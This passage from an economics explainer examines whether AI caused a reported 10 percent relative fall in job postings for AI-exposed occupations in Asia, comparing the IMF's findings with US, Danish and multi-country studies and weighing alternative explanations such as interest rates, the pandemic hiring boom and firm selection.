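The size of the estimate also depends on how the economists compare occupations. They could compare the more exposed half with the less exposed half. They could compare only the top and bottom quarters, which leaves out the occupations in the middle and should produce a bigger gap. Or they could use the exposure score itself and report the change for one standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread.

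The same relationship between exposure and postings can therefore produce very different headline numbers. The table below assumes that exposure scores follow a bell curve and that each equal increase in exposure lowers postings by the same percentage. Each row shows what a reported 10 percent fall would imply for the other two comparisons.

| If the 10 percent compares… | One standard deviation apart | Upper and lower halves | Top and bottom quarters |
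|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation apart | **10%** | 15.5% | 23.5% |
| Upper and lower halves | 6.4% | **10%** | 15.5% |
| Top and bottom quarters | 4.1% | 6.4% | **10%** |

The accounts of the IMF's study don't specify which comparison it used. Most likely, it compared the more exposed half of occupations with the less exposed half. The exposure score comes from a 2023 working paper that divides occupations at the median, and Lee describes two groups of occupations whose postings moved together and then diverged. Two similar studies also split occupations at the median. The World Bank's *Is AI adoption impacting job markets in South Asia?* counts an occupation as exposed if its score is above the median. The other study is AMRO's *Who Takes the Hit?* (2026), by Shu Yu of the World Bank and Xianguo Huang of AMRO, which monitors the economies of Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South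 Korea. Yu and Huang rank occupations by how vulnerable they are to replacement by AI, not by exposure alone, so their groups would differ from the IMF's even with the same dividing line.

### When the gap opened

A single *β* compresses several years into one number. To see when a change happened, economists use an event study, which estimates a separate gap for each month or quarter before and after an event. In the equation, this means replacing the single term *β(Eᵢ × Afterₜ)* with one term for each month:

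*Σₘ βₘ(Eᵢ × Monthₘ)*

*Monthₘ* is 1 in month *m* and 0 in all others. The economists choose a reference month, usually the last one before the event, and set its *β* to zero. Every other *βₘ* then shows how far the exposed occupations had moved ahead of or behind the others, compared with that month. Yu and Huang used both difference-in-differences and an event study on 555 million postings from 84 countries, from the start of 2021 to the middle of 2025.

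Accounts of the IMF's results don't specify the method, but they describe a path of this kind. In these accounts, the two groups moved almost together until some time after ChatGPT's release, diverged in 2024 and 2025, and have since stayed roughly the same distance apart.

The period before ChatGPT is the most useful check on the method. If postings in exposed occupations had already been declining relative to other occupations in 2021 (a pre-trend), at least part of the later gap would probably have opened without AI. The two groups' similar paths make this less likely but don't rule it out, because monthly postings are noisy and a slow drift is hard to see. A relative decline of only 0.2 percent a month would add up to about 8 percent over the 41 months from December 2022 to April 2026. But a steady drift would also have shown up in 2023 and would not have stopped. The IMF's estimates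 stay flat, then fall, then flatten again, which looks more like the result of something that happened in 2024 and 2025.

The figure of "nearly 10 percent since November 2022" is probably the gap at the end of the period rather than the average over it, since the IMF describes a decline that reached nearly 10 percent and stabilised. Suppose the gap was zero throughout 2023, widened steadily to 10 percent over the next two years and stayed there until April 2026. The average since ChatGPT's release, which is what a single before-and-after estimate would measure, would then be only about 4 percent. If the IMF's figure were the average, the latest gap would have to be considerably larger than 10 percent.

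The World Bank found a faster decline in South Asia, where postings for more exposed jobs fell "immediately and substantially" after November 2022, relative to the trend for less exposed jobs. Both results could be right, because the World Bank studied one part of the region and used a composite exposure score. It also found that the drop came from the most exposed jobs with the lowest complementarity, and such a drop might not show in a broader group of exposed occupations. But few employers could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release, so an immediate drop is harder to attribute to AI than one that appears a year or more later. The IMF's slower decline fits better with the time firms take to adopt a new tool.

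### How certain is the figure?

The published accounts don't give a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) for the 10 percent decline. The width of that interval could change how much weight the result deserves. If the standard error of *β*, a measure of its likely random error, were 0.02, the usual 95 percent interval around a 10 percent decline would run from about 6 to 13 percent. If the standard error were 0.05, the interval would run from less than 1 percent to about 18 percent, and it would be hard to tell a large decline from none.

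The precision of the estimate depends much more on the number of distinct occupations, which is in the hundreds at most, than on the forty million postings. All postings for an occupation share one exposure score, so even a million advertisements for programmers provide only one score to compare with demand. If employers across Asia turn away from programmers for some unrelated reason, all those advertisements are affected together. Economists allow for this by clustering standard errors, which means treating all the postings for one occupation as related. Without clustering, the confidence interval would be far too narrow.

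The accounts also don't describe any robustness checks, in which economists repeat an estimate with different choices to see whether the result holds. The most informative checks would be moving the dividing line between more and less exposed occupations, and leaving out programmers. Programming was Kirti's main example, and if the gap shrank to 3 percent without it, the result would reflect one profession more than exposure to AI. Leaving out one country at a time would show whether the average depends mainly on a single large job market.

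The accounts also don't give separate estimates for groups of countries. The small effect in low-income Asia implies a larger than average effect elsewhere, but Lee gives no numbers for either. For example, if half the postings came from economies with no gap, the other half would need a gap of about 20 percent to produce an average of 10 percent.

### How the news put it

Much of the coverage dropped the comparison between groups. Bangkokbiznews reported in its headline, in translation, that AI had cut hiring demand by 10 percent. A reader would take that to mean all hiring, though the article itself gives the comparison correctly. Business Standard's *Shifts in labour market* (2026), an editorial in an Indian newspaper, limits the fall to occupations more exposed to AI but presents it as a plain drop of nearly 10 percent since ChatGPT's release. Mathrubhumi reported in its headline, without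 a figure, that hiring is falling in the jobs AI affects. That claim would be wrong if Asia resembled the growing market in the example, where exposed occupations had more postings than before.

IMF staff contributed to this. In China Daily's account of the launch, Srinivasan gave the 10 percent figure without mentioning the group it was compared with. According to 林's summary, one of Kirti's slides also showed a drop of about 10 percent in demand for jobs where AI is more useful, though 林's article itself includes the comparison.

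The figure compares exposed occupations with others, so it does not mean that total hiring fell by a tenth. Even if AI caused the whole gap and left other occupations untouched, total postings would fall by less. For example, if exposed occupations made up 40 percent of postings, a 10 percent shortfall among them would lower the total by 4 percent.

Another mistake is to read the fall in job advertisements as a fall in the number of workers. Bangkokbiznews warns that the figure doesn't mean employers dismissed 10 percent of the people in these occupations, and Lee flatly denies that a tenth of Asia's jobs disappeared.

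The ANI story on Webindia123 avoids most of these problems by adding that demand fell "relative to less-exposed occupations".

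## Was AI the cause of the fall?

In the IMF's 40 million Asian job postings, there is a gap of nearly 10 percent between occupations more and less exposed to AI. That gap is an effect of AI only if postings for both groups would have changed at the same rate without it.

AI could have caused the gap in more than one way. A publisher may advertise for fewer translators because AI now translates its manuals, because its managers expect AI to translate well enough next year, or because it spent the money for translators' salaries on AI software that turns out to be useless. AI is the cause in all three cases but does the translators' work only in the first. Counting postings doesn't show which case applies.

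If something other than AI caused the fall, it must have hurt exposed occupations more than other occupations in the same industry. It must also explain why there was little change in 2023, a fall in 2024 and 2025, and then a gap that persisted without widening.

### Interest rates and the end of the hiring boom

Lee notes that high interest rates and an economic slowdown coincided with the decline in 2024 and 2025, which makes it hard to attribute the whole decline to AI. Higher rates do the most harm to projects whose returns are years away. Suppose a bank can spend $10 million on a new app that will earn $13 million in five years. At an interest rate of 2 percent, those earnings are worth about $11.8 million today, so the bank hires developers. At 6 percent, they are worth about $9.7 million, so the bank drops the project, though it still needs guards and cashiers now.

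The developers and the guards work in the same country and industry, so the IMF's main comparison does not remove this difference. The control for home working would remove some of it, because staff on such projects mostly work on computers.

The slump could have produced the IMF's figure by reducing postings only somewhat more in exposed occupations than in others. LinkedIn found global hiring nearly 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level, largely because of economic uncertainty and changes in monetary policy, according to the World Economic Forum's *Jobs and the Future of Work* (2026). If a slump of that size lowered postings by 24 percent in exposed occupations and 16 percent in the others, postings in exposed occupations would fall 9.5 percent relative to the others, without any contribution from AI.

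The timing of interest rate changes only partly fits the fall. Most Asian central banks raised rates in 2022 and 2023, and firms can take a year or more to change their plans, so high rates could plausibly have caused a fall in 2024. But the central banks of the Philippines, Indonesia, Thailand and South Korea began cutting rates in the second half of 2024. If high rates had opened the gap, it should probably have started to close by April 2026. China and Japan would make a good test, because China's central bank was lowering rates while most others raised them, and Japan's kept its policy rate below zero until March 2024. If the gap were of similar size in those two countries, it would be hard to attribute it to high interest rates there.

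A related possible cause is the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Technology companies recruited heavily in 2020 and 2021 as shopping, meetings and entertainment moved online, and many later cut back. The IMF's industry control accounts only for cuts that affected all jobs in an industry equally. If technology companies, banks or retailers had hired too many programmers in particular, the control would not account for the cuts that followed.

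Suppose employers normally post 100 jobs in exposed occupations for every 100 in other occupations. A boom raises the first number to 110 by November 2022, and by 2025 it is back at 100. A comparison starting in November 2022 would show a 9 percent relative decline, although demand had only returned to normal.

Such a boom would have pushed postings for exposed occupations ahead of the others in 2021 and 2022. Lee reports that the two groups moved almost together before ChatGPT's release, which is the best evidence against this explanation in Asia. That evidence is weaker if the series began in early 2022, when the boom was near its peak, because the two groups could then look level right up to the correction. The long delay also counts against a correction. American technology companies made many of their largest cuts in late 2022 and early 2023, so employers in Asia would have had to follow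 a year or more later.

### Offshoring, education and changes in advertising

Employers who learned to manage remote workers during the pandemic could then hire them in countries with lower wages. This would reduce U.S. postings for computer work, which is also the work most exposed to AI. Some Asian economies send such work abroad, and others receive it. When an American firm moves accounting jobs to Bangalore, it adds exposed postings in India, which hides some of AI's effect there.

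Shifts in hiring between Asian countries could lower the average change in postings even if the regional total stayed the same. For example, if Singapore had 1,000 postings for accountants and the Philippines had 5,000, and employers shifted 100 from Singapore to Manila, postings would fall by 10 percent in Singapore and rise by 2 percent in the Philippines. If economists gave the two countries equal weight, the average change would be a fall of 4 percent, though the total would still be 6,000.

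The control for home working largely accounts for offshoring, because jobs that can be done from home can often be done from abroad. It works less well where law or language ties a job to one country. For example, a tax adviser and a programmer in Seoul can both work from home, but only the programmer's employer can easily hire in Vietnam instead.

American evidence suggests that remote work matters a great deal in such comparisons. Cerina, Nobili and Rosso (2026), in *Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand*, found that postings for junior staff in exposed occupations fell considerably more than postings for senior staff after ChatGPT's release. But that gap had opened in 2021–22, and remote work accounted for the part that a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed to ChatGPT.

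Education is harder to rule out. Atkinson and Yamco, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, studied employment among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI. They warned that another factor linked to exposure, such as education, might explain the pattern they found. The same could be true in Asia, where exposed jobs are often graduate jobs. If universities produced graduates faster than employers created posts for them, a bank could fill its analyst jobs with one advertisement instead of three. Lee doesn't mention education when describing the IMF's controls.

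AI may have changed how employers advertise. An applicant can now produce a tailored letter in seconds, so a job that used to attract 80 applications may attract 800. The employer might respond by taking the advertisement down after a day, not repeating it, or recruiting through personal contacts instead. Each of these responses lowers the count of postings, mostly for office jobs. AI would then have caused the fall in postings without reducing the number of people employers want to hire.

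None of the IMF's controls removes this effect, because it would change advertising for analysts more than for guards at the same bank. Hiring records would show it. If postings for analysts had fallen by 10 percent relative to those for guards, but hires of analysts had not changed relative to hires of guards, the change would be in the advertising.

### A decline that began before ChatGPT

Economists in the United States have used longer series of postings to test the claim that AI caused the fall, and one of their results seriously challenges it. In May 2026 Richard Audoly, Miles Guerin and Giorgio Topa of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published an event study on the blog Liberty Street Economics. They used American postings from Lightcast for 2018 to 2025 and an exposure score from Anthropic.

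Anthropic scores each occupation from 0 to 1 based on its tasks. A task scores higher if AI could in theory do most of it, if it appears in records of AI use, and if people mostly hand it over to AI instead of asking for help with it. Tasks that take up more of workers' time count for more. Audoly, Guerin and Topa counted occupations scoring at least 0.2 as highly exposed, and other cutoffs gave similar results. Less than 10 percent of workers and of vacancies are in occupations that score 0.4 or more, and 40 percent of workers are in occupations that score zero.

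The three economists' chart shows the gap between the two groups in each quarter, relative to the third quarter of 2022, the last before ChatGPT's release. Exposed occupations had begun to fall behind before 2022. The chart shows no clear additional break in the trend after the release, and the gap stopped widening after 2023, which the economists consider at odds with AI gradually displacing workers.

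Audoly, Guerin and Topa also compared junior and senior postings within the highly exposed occupations. If AI were taking over beginners' work, junior postings should have fallen further than senior ones, but the gap fluctuated with no clear trend. The New York Fed's own surveys also suggest that AI's effect on hiring was limited, since significantly more firms in its district reported retraining workers in exposed jobs than reducing hiring. The researchers concluded that AI may be contributing to the slowdown in hiring but is not its main cause.

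The American decline began too early for ChatGPT to have started it, but AI could still be the reason it lasted. The end of the pandemic boom may have pushed exposed postings down until 2023, and AI may then have kept them from recovering. The line on the chart would flatten in that case, but it would also flatten if AI had no effect and demand for these jobs had settled at a lower level, so the chart doesn't show which explanation is right.

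A second weakness is that the comparison covers the whole economy. The three economists controlled for lasting differences between occupations and for changes that affected every occupation, but they describe no control for industry or remote work. A slump at technology companies, which employ many workers exposed to AI, would appear in their chart as a decline in exposed occupations.

### Comparing jobs that are more alike

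One way around this is to compare jobs that have more in common. Liu, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper, used 285 million American postings that Lightcast collected from the start of 2018 to the middle of 2025. They compared occupations with similar exposure to generative AI but different risks of substitution, meaning that AI replaces the workers. This is like comparing telemarketers with lawyers, who have similar exposure scores, instead of with farm workers. Higher interest rates or a shift to remote work would affect many computer jobs whether or not AI can replace the workers, so much of that effect should cancel out.

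Postings for occupations with above-median substitution scores fell by an average of 12 percent relative to those below the median. The relative fall was 6 percent in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 18 percent by the third. It was larger in administrative support (40 percent) and professional services (30 percent). Among entry-level jobs, it was 18 percent for postings that didn't require an advanced degree and 20 percent for those that didn't require long experience.

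A decline that keeps growing is hard to explain as a correction after the pandemic, which should have ended by now. But a trend already under way in 2022 would also produce a steadily growing decline. Such a trend is plausible in administrative support, because American offices have been replacing secretaries and filing clerks with software for decades. The 40 percent figure is good evidence that AI was the cause only if postings for this work kept pace with the others until ChatGPT appeared. The entry-level figures should be read with the same caution, because Cerina and colleagues traced the junior–senior difference back to 2021–22.

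A different remedy is to compare occupations within industries, as the IMF did. Dodini and Smith did this for Texas in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, published by the Dallas Fed in September 2026, using Lightcast postings and Anthropic's data on the use of Claude. They estimated how postings changed with each 10-percentage-point difference in the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate. For example, that share is nearly 5 percent for medical records technicians. Compared with postings for those technicians, postings for an occupation with a share of about 15 percent would have fallen 5 percent by the end of 2023 and about 8 percent by the first quarter of 2025. The same model gave similar results for the whole United States.

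Dodini and Smith then followed Texas firms that appeared in the data throughout the period, and scored each firm's exposure to AI by the jobs it had advertised before ChatGPT. The more exposed firms reduced their postings by 5 to 6 percent by mid-2024 and by 8 to 9 percent by early 2026. These falls are about the same as those across occupations, so old firms closing and new ones opening with fewer staff can't explain most of the decline. Following the same firms also guards against distortion when a data supplier adds or loses employers.

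The surviving firms also changed what they advertised. For each 10 percent more automatable that AI was set to make a firm's earlier jobs, the jobs it posted after the release had 2 percentage points fewer automatable tasks, a drop of nearly half relative to the average. This shift looks more like replacement by AI than a shortage of money, which might have led firms to cut advertising across the board. But high interest rates could produce a similar shift if firms cancelled their software projects first. Dodini and Smith's written account doesn't discuss how the two kinds of job moved before ChatGPT, so it doesn't answer the New York Fed's main objection.

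Dodini and Smith calculate that AI lowered total online postings in Texas by about 1.8 percent in 2024 and 2.6 percent in 2025. In a staff note, economists at the Federal Reserve in Washington (2026) concluded that AI had not contributed even modestly to the national slowdown in postings. Part of the difference may lie in what firms did with the money they saved. The Washington economists studied totals for firms and industries, and they explain the lack of an effect by suggesting that postings for other priorities offset any large losses in some occupations. Dodini and Smith converted a relative decline into a total, which requires assuming that occupations AI can't automate gained nothing from the change. That doesn't settle the matter, though, because they also found that exposed firms in Texas posted fewer jobs overall.

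### Why studies with similar data disagree

Cerina and colleagues studied 368 million American postings from 2016 to 2025. They found that postings in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 8.6 percent after November 2022 relative to less exposed ones, and they consider the effect causal. Four of the five studies below, including this one, rely on the same American supplier, Lightcast, so a fault in its data could affect all four.

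| Study | Postings | Groups compared | Main controls | Relative decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF, as described by Lee | About 40 million, 19 Asian economies, to April 2026 | More and less exposed, by the abilities AI can imitate | Country, industry and month; home working | Nearly 10% since November 2022 |
| Liberty Street Economics | United States, 2018–2025 | Above and below 0.2 on Anthropic's score | Occupation; economy-wide changes | Began before 2022, stable after 2023 |
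| Liu and colleagues | 285 million, United States, 2018 to mid-2025 | Above and below median substitution risk | Similar exposure to AI | 12% on average, 18% by the third year |
| Dodini and Smith | Texas, to early 2025 for this result | 10 points apart in share of automatable tasks | Industry | 5% by the end of 2023, about 8% by early 2025 |
| Cerina and colleagues | 368 million, United States, 2016–2025 | Most exposed quarter and less exposed occupations | Location, among others | About 8.6% |

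All five found that exposed or replaceable occupations lost ground. They differ on when the decline began, whether it has stopped, and how much of it to attribute to AI. The percentages in the last column do not measure the same quantity, because each team used a different cutoff between its groups.

The choice of exposure measure affects the causal interpretation as well as the size of the result. Cerina and colleagues found that the decline matched where people use language models more closely than where AI is capable of doing the work. This supports the view that AI contributed to the decline in America, because AI can hardly have replaced workers in jobs where nobody uses it. However, weak hiring can also lead firms to use more AI. The finding also complicates the interpretation of the IMF's result, which relies on a score based on capability. Asian employers may use AI mainly where it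 is most capable, or the IMF's score may also pick up something else about office work, such as its dependence on graduates or on cheap credit.

The New York Fed and World Bank teams used data from the same supplier, starting in 2018, but reported their results differently. An average for the years after ChatGPT can hide a decline that started early, while a quarterly chart shows it. Starting in 2018 gives both teams two ordinary years before the pandemic for comparison. The study of 84 countries by Yu and Huang starts in 2021, in the middle of the hiring boom, so it has no normal period to compare with. Its results are also less independent than they look, because Shu Yu also co-wrote the World Bank paper.

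Industry controls may explain much of the disagreement between the New York and Dallas economists. Both used Lightcast's postings and Anthropic's data, and Dodini and Smith's results for the whole country resemble those for Texas. If technology companies boomed in 2021 and began to shrink in 2022 without changing their mix of programmers and other staff, exposed occupations would fall behind in the economy as a whole before ChatGPT existed, but not within any industry. Audoly, Guerin and Topa could check this by repeating their event study within industries. If the early decline disappeared, their main objection to AI as the cause would be much weaker.

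Countries may differ because firms adopted AI at different times. In Texas the gap had reached 5 percent by the end of 2023, when the gap the IMF found in Asia had hardly opened, which would make sense if American firms adopted AI sooner. In a Dallas Fed survey, 40 percent of Texas firms were using AI by the middle of 2024, and two-thirds were by May 2026. But a fall of 5 percent within 13 months of ChatGPT's release is fast for any new technology, and some of it may well be an after-effect of the hiring boom.

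### How well the case holds for Asia

The New York Fed's objection applies to Asia only if exposed occupations there had also begun to fall behind before November 2022, and Lee's account suggests that they had not. The IMF's design is also stronger in its controls. It accounts for industry, which the New York study does not, and for remote work, which distorted simple comparisons of junior and senior jobs in America.

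The study's weak spot is that little information is public about the years before ChatGPT. Two lines on a chart can look almost parallel even if one slips by 2 or 3 percent relative to the other, and a slip of that size would be a fifth or more of the final gap. The World Bank's finding of an immediate drop in South Asia adds to the doubt, because that drop came too early to be easily attributed to AI.

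Of the other possible explanations, the IMF's controls account least well for interest rates and changes in job advertising, because both can affect analysts and guards at the same bank differently. High rates explain the fall in postings better than they explain why the gap persisted after central banks cut rates. A lasting change in job advertising could explain both. If the two factors combined had lowered postings for AI-exposed jobs by 3 percent relative to other postings, AI would account for a fall of about 7 percent instead of 10. The controls also remove any damage that AI did to whole industries, which would make the estimate of its effect too low.

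AI is therefore the most likely single cause of the gap in Asia, and probably explains a good part of it. The evidence is too thin to show that AI explains the whole gap, or to estimate its share reliably. The evidence is even weaker on whether AI was doing the work or employers only expected it to. If AI was doing the work, postings for exposed jobs should have fallen most at the firms that use it.

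## Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer people?

In the IMF's data, firms that use AI seem to be hiring more people. The data cover 40 million postings from 19 Asian economies. About 6 percent of the firms ask for AI skills, and the IMF counts these as AI adopters. Lee and Webindia123 both report that adopters' demand for workers grew faster than other firms', even in occupations highly exposed to AI, but neither reports how much faster.

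AI may not be why adopting firms grew. Expanding firms may be quicker to adopt it, and a firm can also grow by taking customers from competitors, who then hire less. Economists who tried to account for earlier growth mostly found that adopting firms shift hiring away from junior or technical recruits. Total employment held up at large firms, but in Denmark it fell behind at small ones.

### Asking for AI skills and using AI

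A firm can use AI without mentioning it in a job advertisement. An insurer in Jakarta, for example, might buy claims software with AI built in, train its current staff to use it and keep posting the same job descriptions. Lee therefore presents the 6 percent as a lower bound.

Surveys give far higher figures for AI adoption. *Most Asia-Pacific firms use AI for tasks without cutting jobs* (Lim, 2026) reported that 74 percent of 504 companies in the region had deployed or piloted AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms actively use AI.

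The surveys probably count too many firms as adopters for a study of hiring. A pilot project with five people counts as adoption in the Asian survey, and executives in the other survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The 6 percent figure may be closer to the share of firms that depend on AI enough to recruit for it, though it includes some that shouldn't count, such as those that add "AI skills" to an advertisement because it sounds modern. It also covers only firms that advertise online, so the share asking for AI skills must be lower among all Asian firms, including street stalls and family workshops.

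Only 6 of every 100 firms in the IMF's data ask for AI skills. If half of all the firms use AI, then 44 of the other 94 use it too. The IMF would then be comparing firms that recruit for AI skills with a mixture of AI users and non-users, rather than users with non-users.

More importantly, the IMF's method will tend to miss firms that use AI to avoid hiring and pick up those that hire people to work with AI. For example, an accounting office with twelve staff might not replace a departing clerk because ChatGPT now drafts the letters. It would post no advertisement, so the study wouldn't count it as an adopter.

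Firms that advertise more jobs are also more likely to count as adopters by chance, because at least one of their postings is more likely to mention AI. If each posting has a 1 percent chance of mentioning AI, a firm with 10 postings has about a 10 percent chance of counting as an adopter, and a firm with 100 postings has about a 63 percent chance. A firm that expands would often become an "adopter" without changing how it uses AI. The IMF could avoid this by classifying firms on their early postings and measuring their growth afterwards, but the published accounts don't describe when or how it classified them.

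### Growing firms adopt sooner

Even knowing exactly which firms use AI would not be enough to measure its effect on hiring, because firms choose whether to adopt it. Suppose a software company's postings grew by 10 percent a year before it adopted AI and by 8 percent a year afterwards, while the postings of a rival without AI grew by 2 percent a year throughout. Comparing the two firms after adoption would show the adopter's postings growing four times as fast as its rival's, but would miss that their growth had slowed.

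Economists call this problem selection, and there is direct evidence of it. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, studied the adoption of GitHub Copilot, an AI system that writes and completes code, at 5,414 multinational firms. Together, these firms employ 38 percent of American programmers. The early adopters had been hiring more people before Copilot existed. They were also larger and had older, more technical workforces. Yotzov and colleagues likewise found more AI use at younger and more productive firms.

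Neither Lee nor Webindia123 describes the IMF correcting for how fast firms were growing before they adopted AI. The same doubt applies to the Federal Reserve note *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), which found no contribution from AI to the slowdown in American job postings and no reduction in postings at firms with higher AI adoption. If those firms would otherwise have expanded, AI could have reduced their hiring even though their postings did not fall.

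Raymond and Dillon dealt with selection through a natural experiment, in which chance or routine takes the place of random assignment. Firms review their software purchases on schedules set well ahead, so some could buy Copilot soon after its launch while others had to wait, for reasons that had little to do with how fast they were growing. Among firms that adopted because of a review, technical hiring per quarter was 29 percent lower after one year. The fall was mostly in junior roles that consist largely of coding, and firms shifted towards experienced people and jobs that combine some coding with broader design work.

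Copilot had no measurable effect on the number of technical staff or on how many left. That is less odd than it sounds, because employment follows hiring slowly. A firm with 1,000 technical staff that normally hires 40 a quarter would hire about 12 fewer, or fewer than 50 over a full year, which is easy to miss among the ordinary ups and downs of staffing. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, though a 29 percent fall in hiring is hardly a result that flatters the product.)

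*AI Adoption and Firm Size* (Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler, 2026), a study from Denmark's central bank, addresses selection by comparing each firm with its own past. It combines an official survey of firms' technology with a register of every wage payment in the country. For firms that first used AI in 2023, it projects employment from each firm's earlier trend and measures how far actual employment fell short. Adopters fell 6 percent further behind than non-adopters after two years, and 11 percent further by late 2025.

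The whole gap came from firms with fewer than 100 full-time staff. These firms recruited less but did not lay off more people. The shortfall was 25 percent in exposed occupations and 7 percent in others.

A firm's past growth doesn't reliably predict its future growth. A company that doubled its staff from 10 to 20 in two years will probably not have 40 two years later, whether or not it buys AI, and small adopters may include many such companies. But a general slowdown should affect the hiring of receptionists and drivers about as much as the hiring of analysts. The shortfall was much larger in occupations exposed to AI, which makes it more likely that AI had an effect.

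The Danish and Asian results cover different firms, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. The Danish survey asked firms whether they used AI, so its adopters could include small offices that never advertised for an AI skill. The IMF's adopters are firms whose online postings mention AI, which probably makes them larger on average. Among larger firms, Bonin and colleagues found no decline either.

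### Productivity and tasks in 41 countries

Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used the same kind of measure as the IMF, inferring adoption from job advertisements that involve generative AI. Their data are much larger, with 1.25 billion postings and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They also have a model of why an adopting firm might want more of some workers and fewer of others. In simplified form:

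*change in demand for a type of worker = firm-wide productivity effect + change in that type's tasks*

The productivity effect is the same for everyone in the firm. If AI makes the firm more efficient, the firm can lower its prices, win more business and need more workers of every kind. The task effect differs by type of worker, because AI takes over some workers' tasks and creates new ones for others.

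A hypothetical law firm employs 40 junior and 60 senior lawyers. AI brings in enough extra business to raise demand for both groups by 4 percent. It also drafts contracts that juniors used to write, which lowers demand for juniors by 6 percent, and creates more checking for seniors, which raises demand for seniors by 2 percent. Junior employment falls by 2 percent, to about 39, and senior employment rises by 6 percent, to about 64. The firm employs nearly 3 percent more lawyers in total, even though AI took over some of the juniors' work.

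To separate the effect of adopting AI from the effect of growth, Chandar and Klein Teeselink compared foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies, before and after adoption. Head offices often choose technology for a whole group, so if a Dutch bank adopts AI, its Thai subsidiary may receive the new tools whether or not business in Thailand is booming. The comparison therefore helps rule out cases where a local boom leads a subsidiary to buy AI and hire at the same time. It works less well when a company is growing worldwide, since a bank expanding everywhere might both adopt AI and hire in Thailand.

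Affiliates of adopting companies reduced the junior share of their workforce relative to other affiliates. Most of the change came from growth in senior employment, and a smaller part from a fall in junior employment. Total employment and productivity seem to have grown modestly, but Chandar and Klein Teeselink call the evidence for both only suggestive.

Business Standard's *AI adoption driving hiring, but mostly for senior-level roles* (2026), which appears to describe the same research, reports that the number of senior employees at companies adopting AI rose by 6.7 percent over five years, while the number of juniors fell by 3 percent. If these companies adopted AI after ChatGPT's release, which was less than four years before the article appeared, the five years must include some time before adoption. Neither figure can safely be read as the effect of AI alone.

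The difference between senior and junior jobs may explain part of the IMF's result. In the affiliates, senior employment shifted towards exposed occupations, while junior employment probably shifted away from them. A combined count of adopting firms' senior and junior postings in exposed occupations could therefore rise even if junior openings fell.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) found a worse outcome for juniors in the United States, where junior employment at firms that adopted generative AI fell sharply relative to other firms after adoption. They used the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms, and identified adopters by their postings for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a firm's work. Like the IMF's method, theirs misses firms that use AI without advertising for it, so that omission alone can't explain why the IMF's adopters did so well.

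### A change in what firms hire for

Economists can compare firms by how much of their work AI could do, instead of by whether they have adopted it. *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* (Khosravi and Liu, 2026) does this with 77.8 million job postings from 2021 to mid-2025, covering 186 countries and 37,395 firm-country pairs. A pair is one firm's hiring in one country, so a hotel chain that recruits in Japan and Vietnam counts twice. Comparing firms this way avoids having to guess which ones use AI, but a firm with a lot of work that AI could do may never use it.

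The main finding is that firms changed the mix of jobs they advertised more than the number. The most exposed firms advertised a smaller share of routine jobs that AI can easily take over and a larger share of jobs that involve communication and judgement. LinkUp, which supplied the postings, stresses in its summary, *Inside the AI Revolution*, that total hiring stayed steady.

But Khosravi and Liu also found that in advanced economies, the chance that an exposed firm posted any vacancy in a given quarter fell by more than 10 percentage points after ChatGPT's release. Total postings could still hold steady if the firms that stopped advertising were small recruiters. Suppose 70 firms post 100 jobs each per quarter and another 10 post 2 each. If the 10 small recruiters stop, the total falls by only 0.3 percent. It would fit the Danish evidence if large employers kept advertising while many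 smaller ones stopped. The data begin in 2021, though, during the pandemic hiring boom, so some of these firms may just have returned to their usual habits.

The tasks within a job can also change. *Generative AI and Firm Hiring Demand* tracks which jobs firms advertise, while *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) also examines the tasks listed in each American posting. Advertised work became less exposed to AI, and a shift in hiring from some jobs to others accounted for 52 percent of that change on average. Firms also rewrote jobs to include fewer exposed tasks. For example, a bank that still advertises for an "analyst" may now want someone to question clients about a loan rather than type up the figures, but a count by occupation would show no change.

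American data on AI agents suggest that the amount of hiring may be changing too. According to *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026), total postings later grew more slowly at firms more exposed to the growing use of agents, but postings that expected the worker to use AI were hardly affected. The IMF uses these postings to identify adopters, so its adopters may be firms with many of the jobs for which postings slowed least.

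### Growing at a competitor's expense

Even if AI did make adopting firms grow, the effect on the whole market could be negative. Imagine 100 translators in one city, each of whom translates 10 documents a month. One agency employs 40 of them and the other agencies employ 60. The first agency adopts AI, which lets each of its translators finish 12.5 documents. It cuts its prices and attracts customers, mostly from the other agencies. Lower prices also bring in some new business, so the market grows by 5 percent:

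| | Documents before | Translators before | Documents after | Translators after | Change in translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting agency | 400 | 40 | 600 | 48 | +20% |
| Other agencies | 600 | 60 | 450 | 45 | −25% |
| **Whole market** | **1,000** | **100** | **1,050** | **93** | **−7%** |

Suppose also that a quarter of translators leave their jobs each year. In a normal year, the adopting agency advertises 10 jobs to replace those who leave, and the others advertise 15. In the year of the change, the adopting agency needs 10 replacements and 8 additional translators, so it posts 18 jobs. The others need 15 fewer translators and 15 leave, so they post no jobs and nobody is dismissed. Postings at the adopting agency rise by 80 percent, while translator postings across the city fall from 25 to 18, or 28 percent.

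The other agencies are shrinking because their competitor adopted AI, so they don't show what would have happened without it. An economist who compared the agencies would conclude that AI is good for translators' jobs, but the comparison doesn't support that conclusion.

The result depends on how much new business the lower prices attract. If the market had grown by 12 percent, to 1,120 documents, the other agencies would have kept 520 documents and 52 translators, and the city would still have 100 translators in total. With any more growth, it would need more translators than before. It would also be a mistake to assume that total demand for workers must fall because some firms replace labour with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) describes such replacement, but warns that total demand could still rise, for example if demand for people who deploy and maintain AI systems grew faster than other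 jobs were lost.

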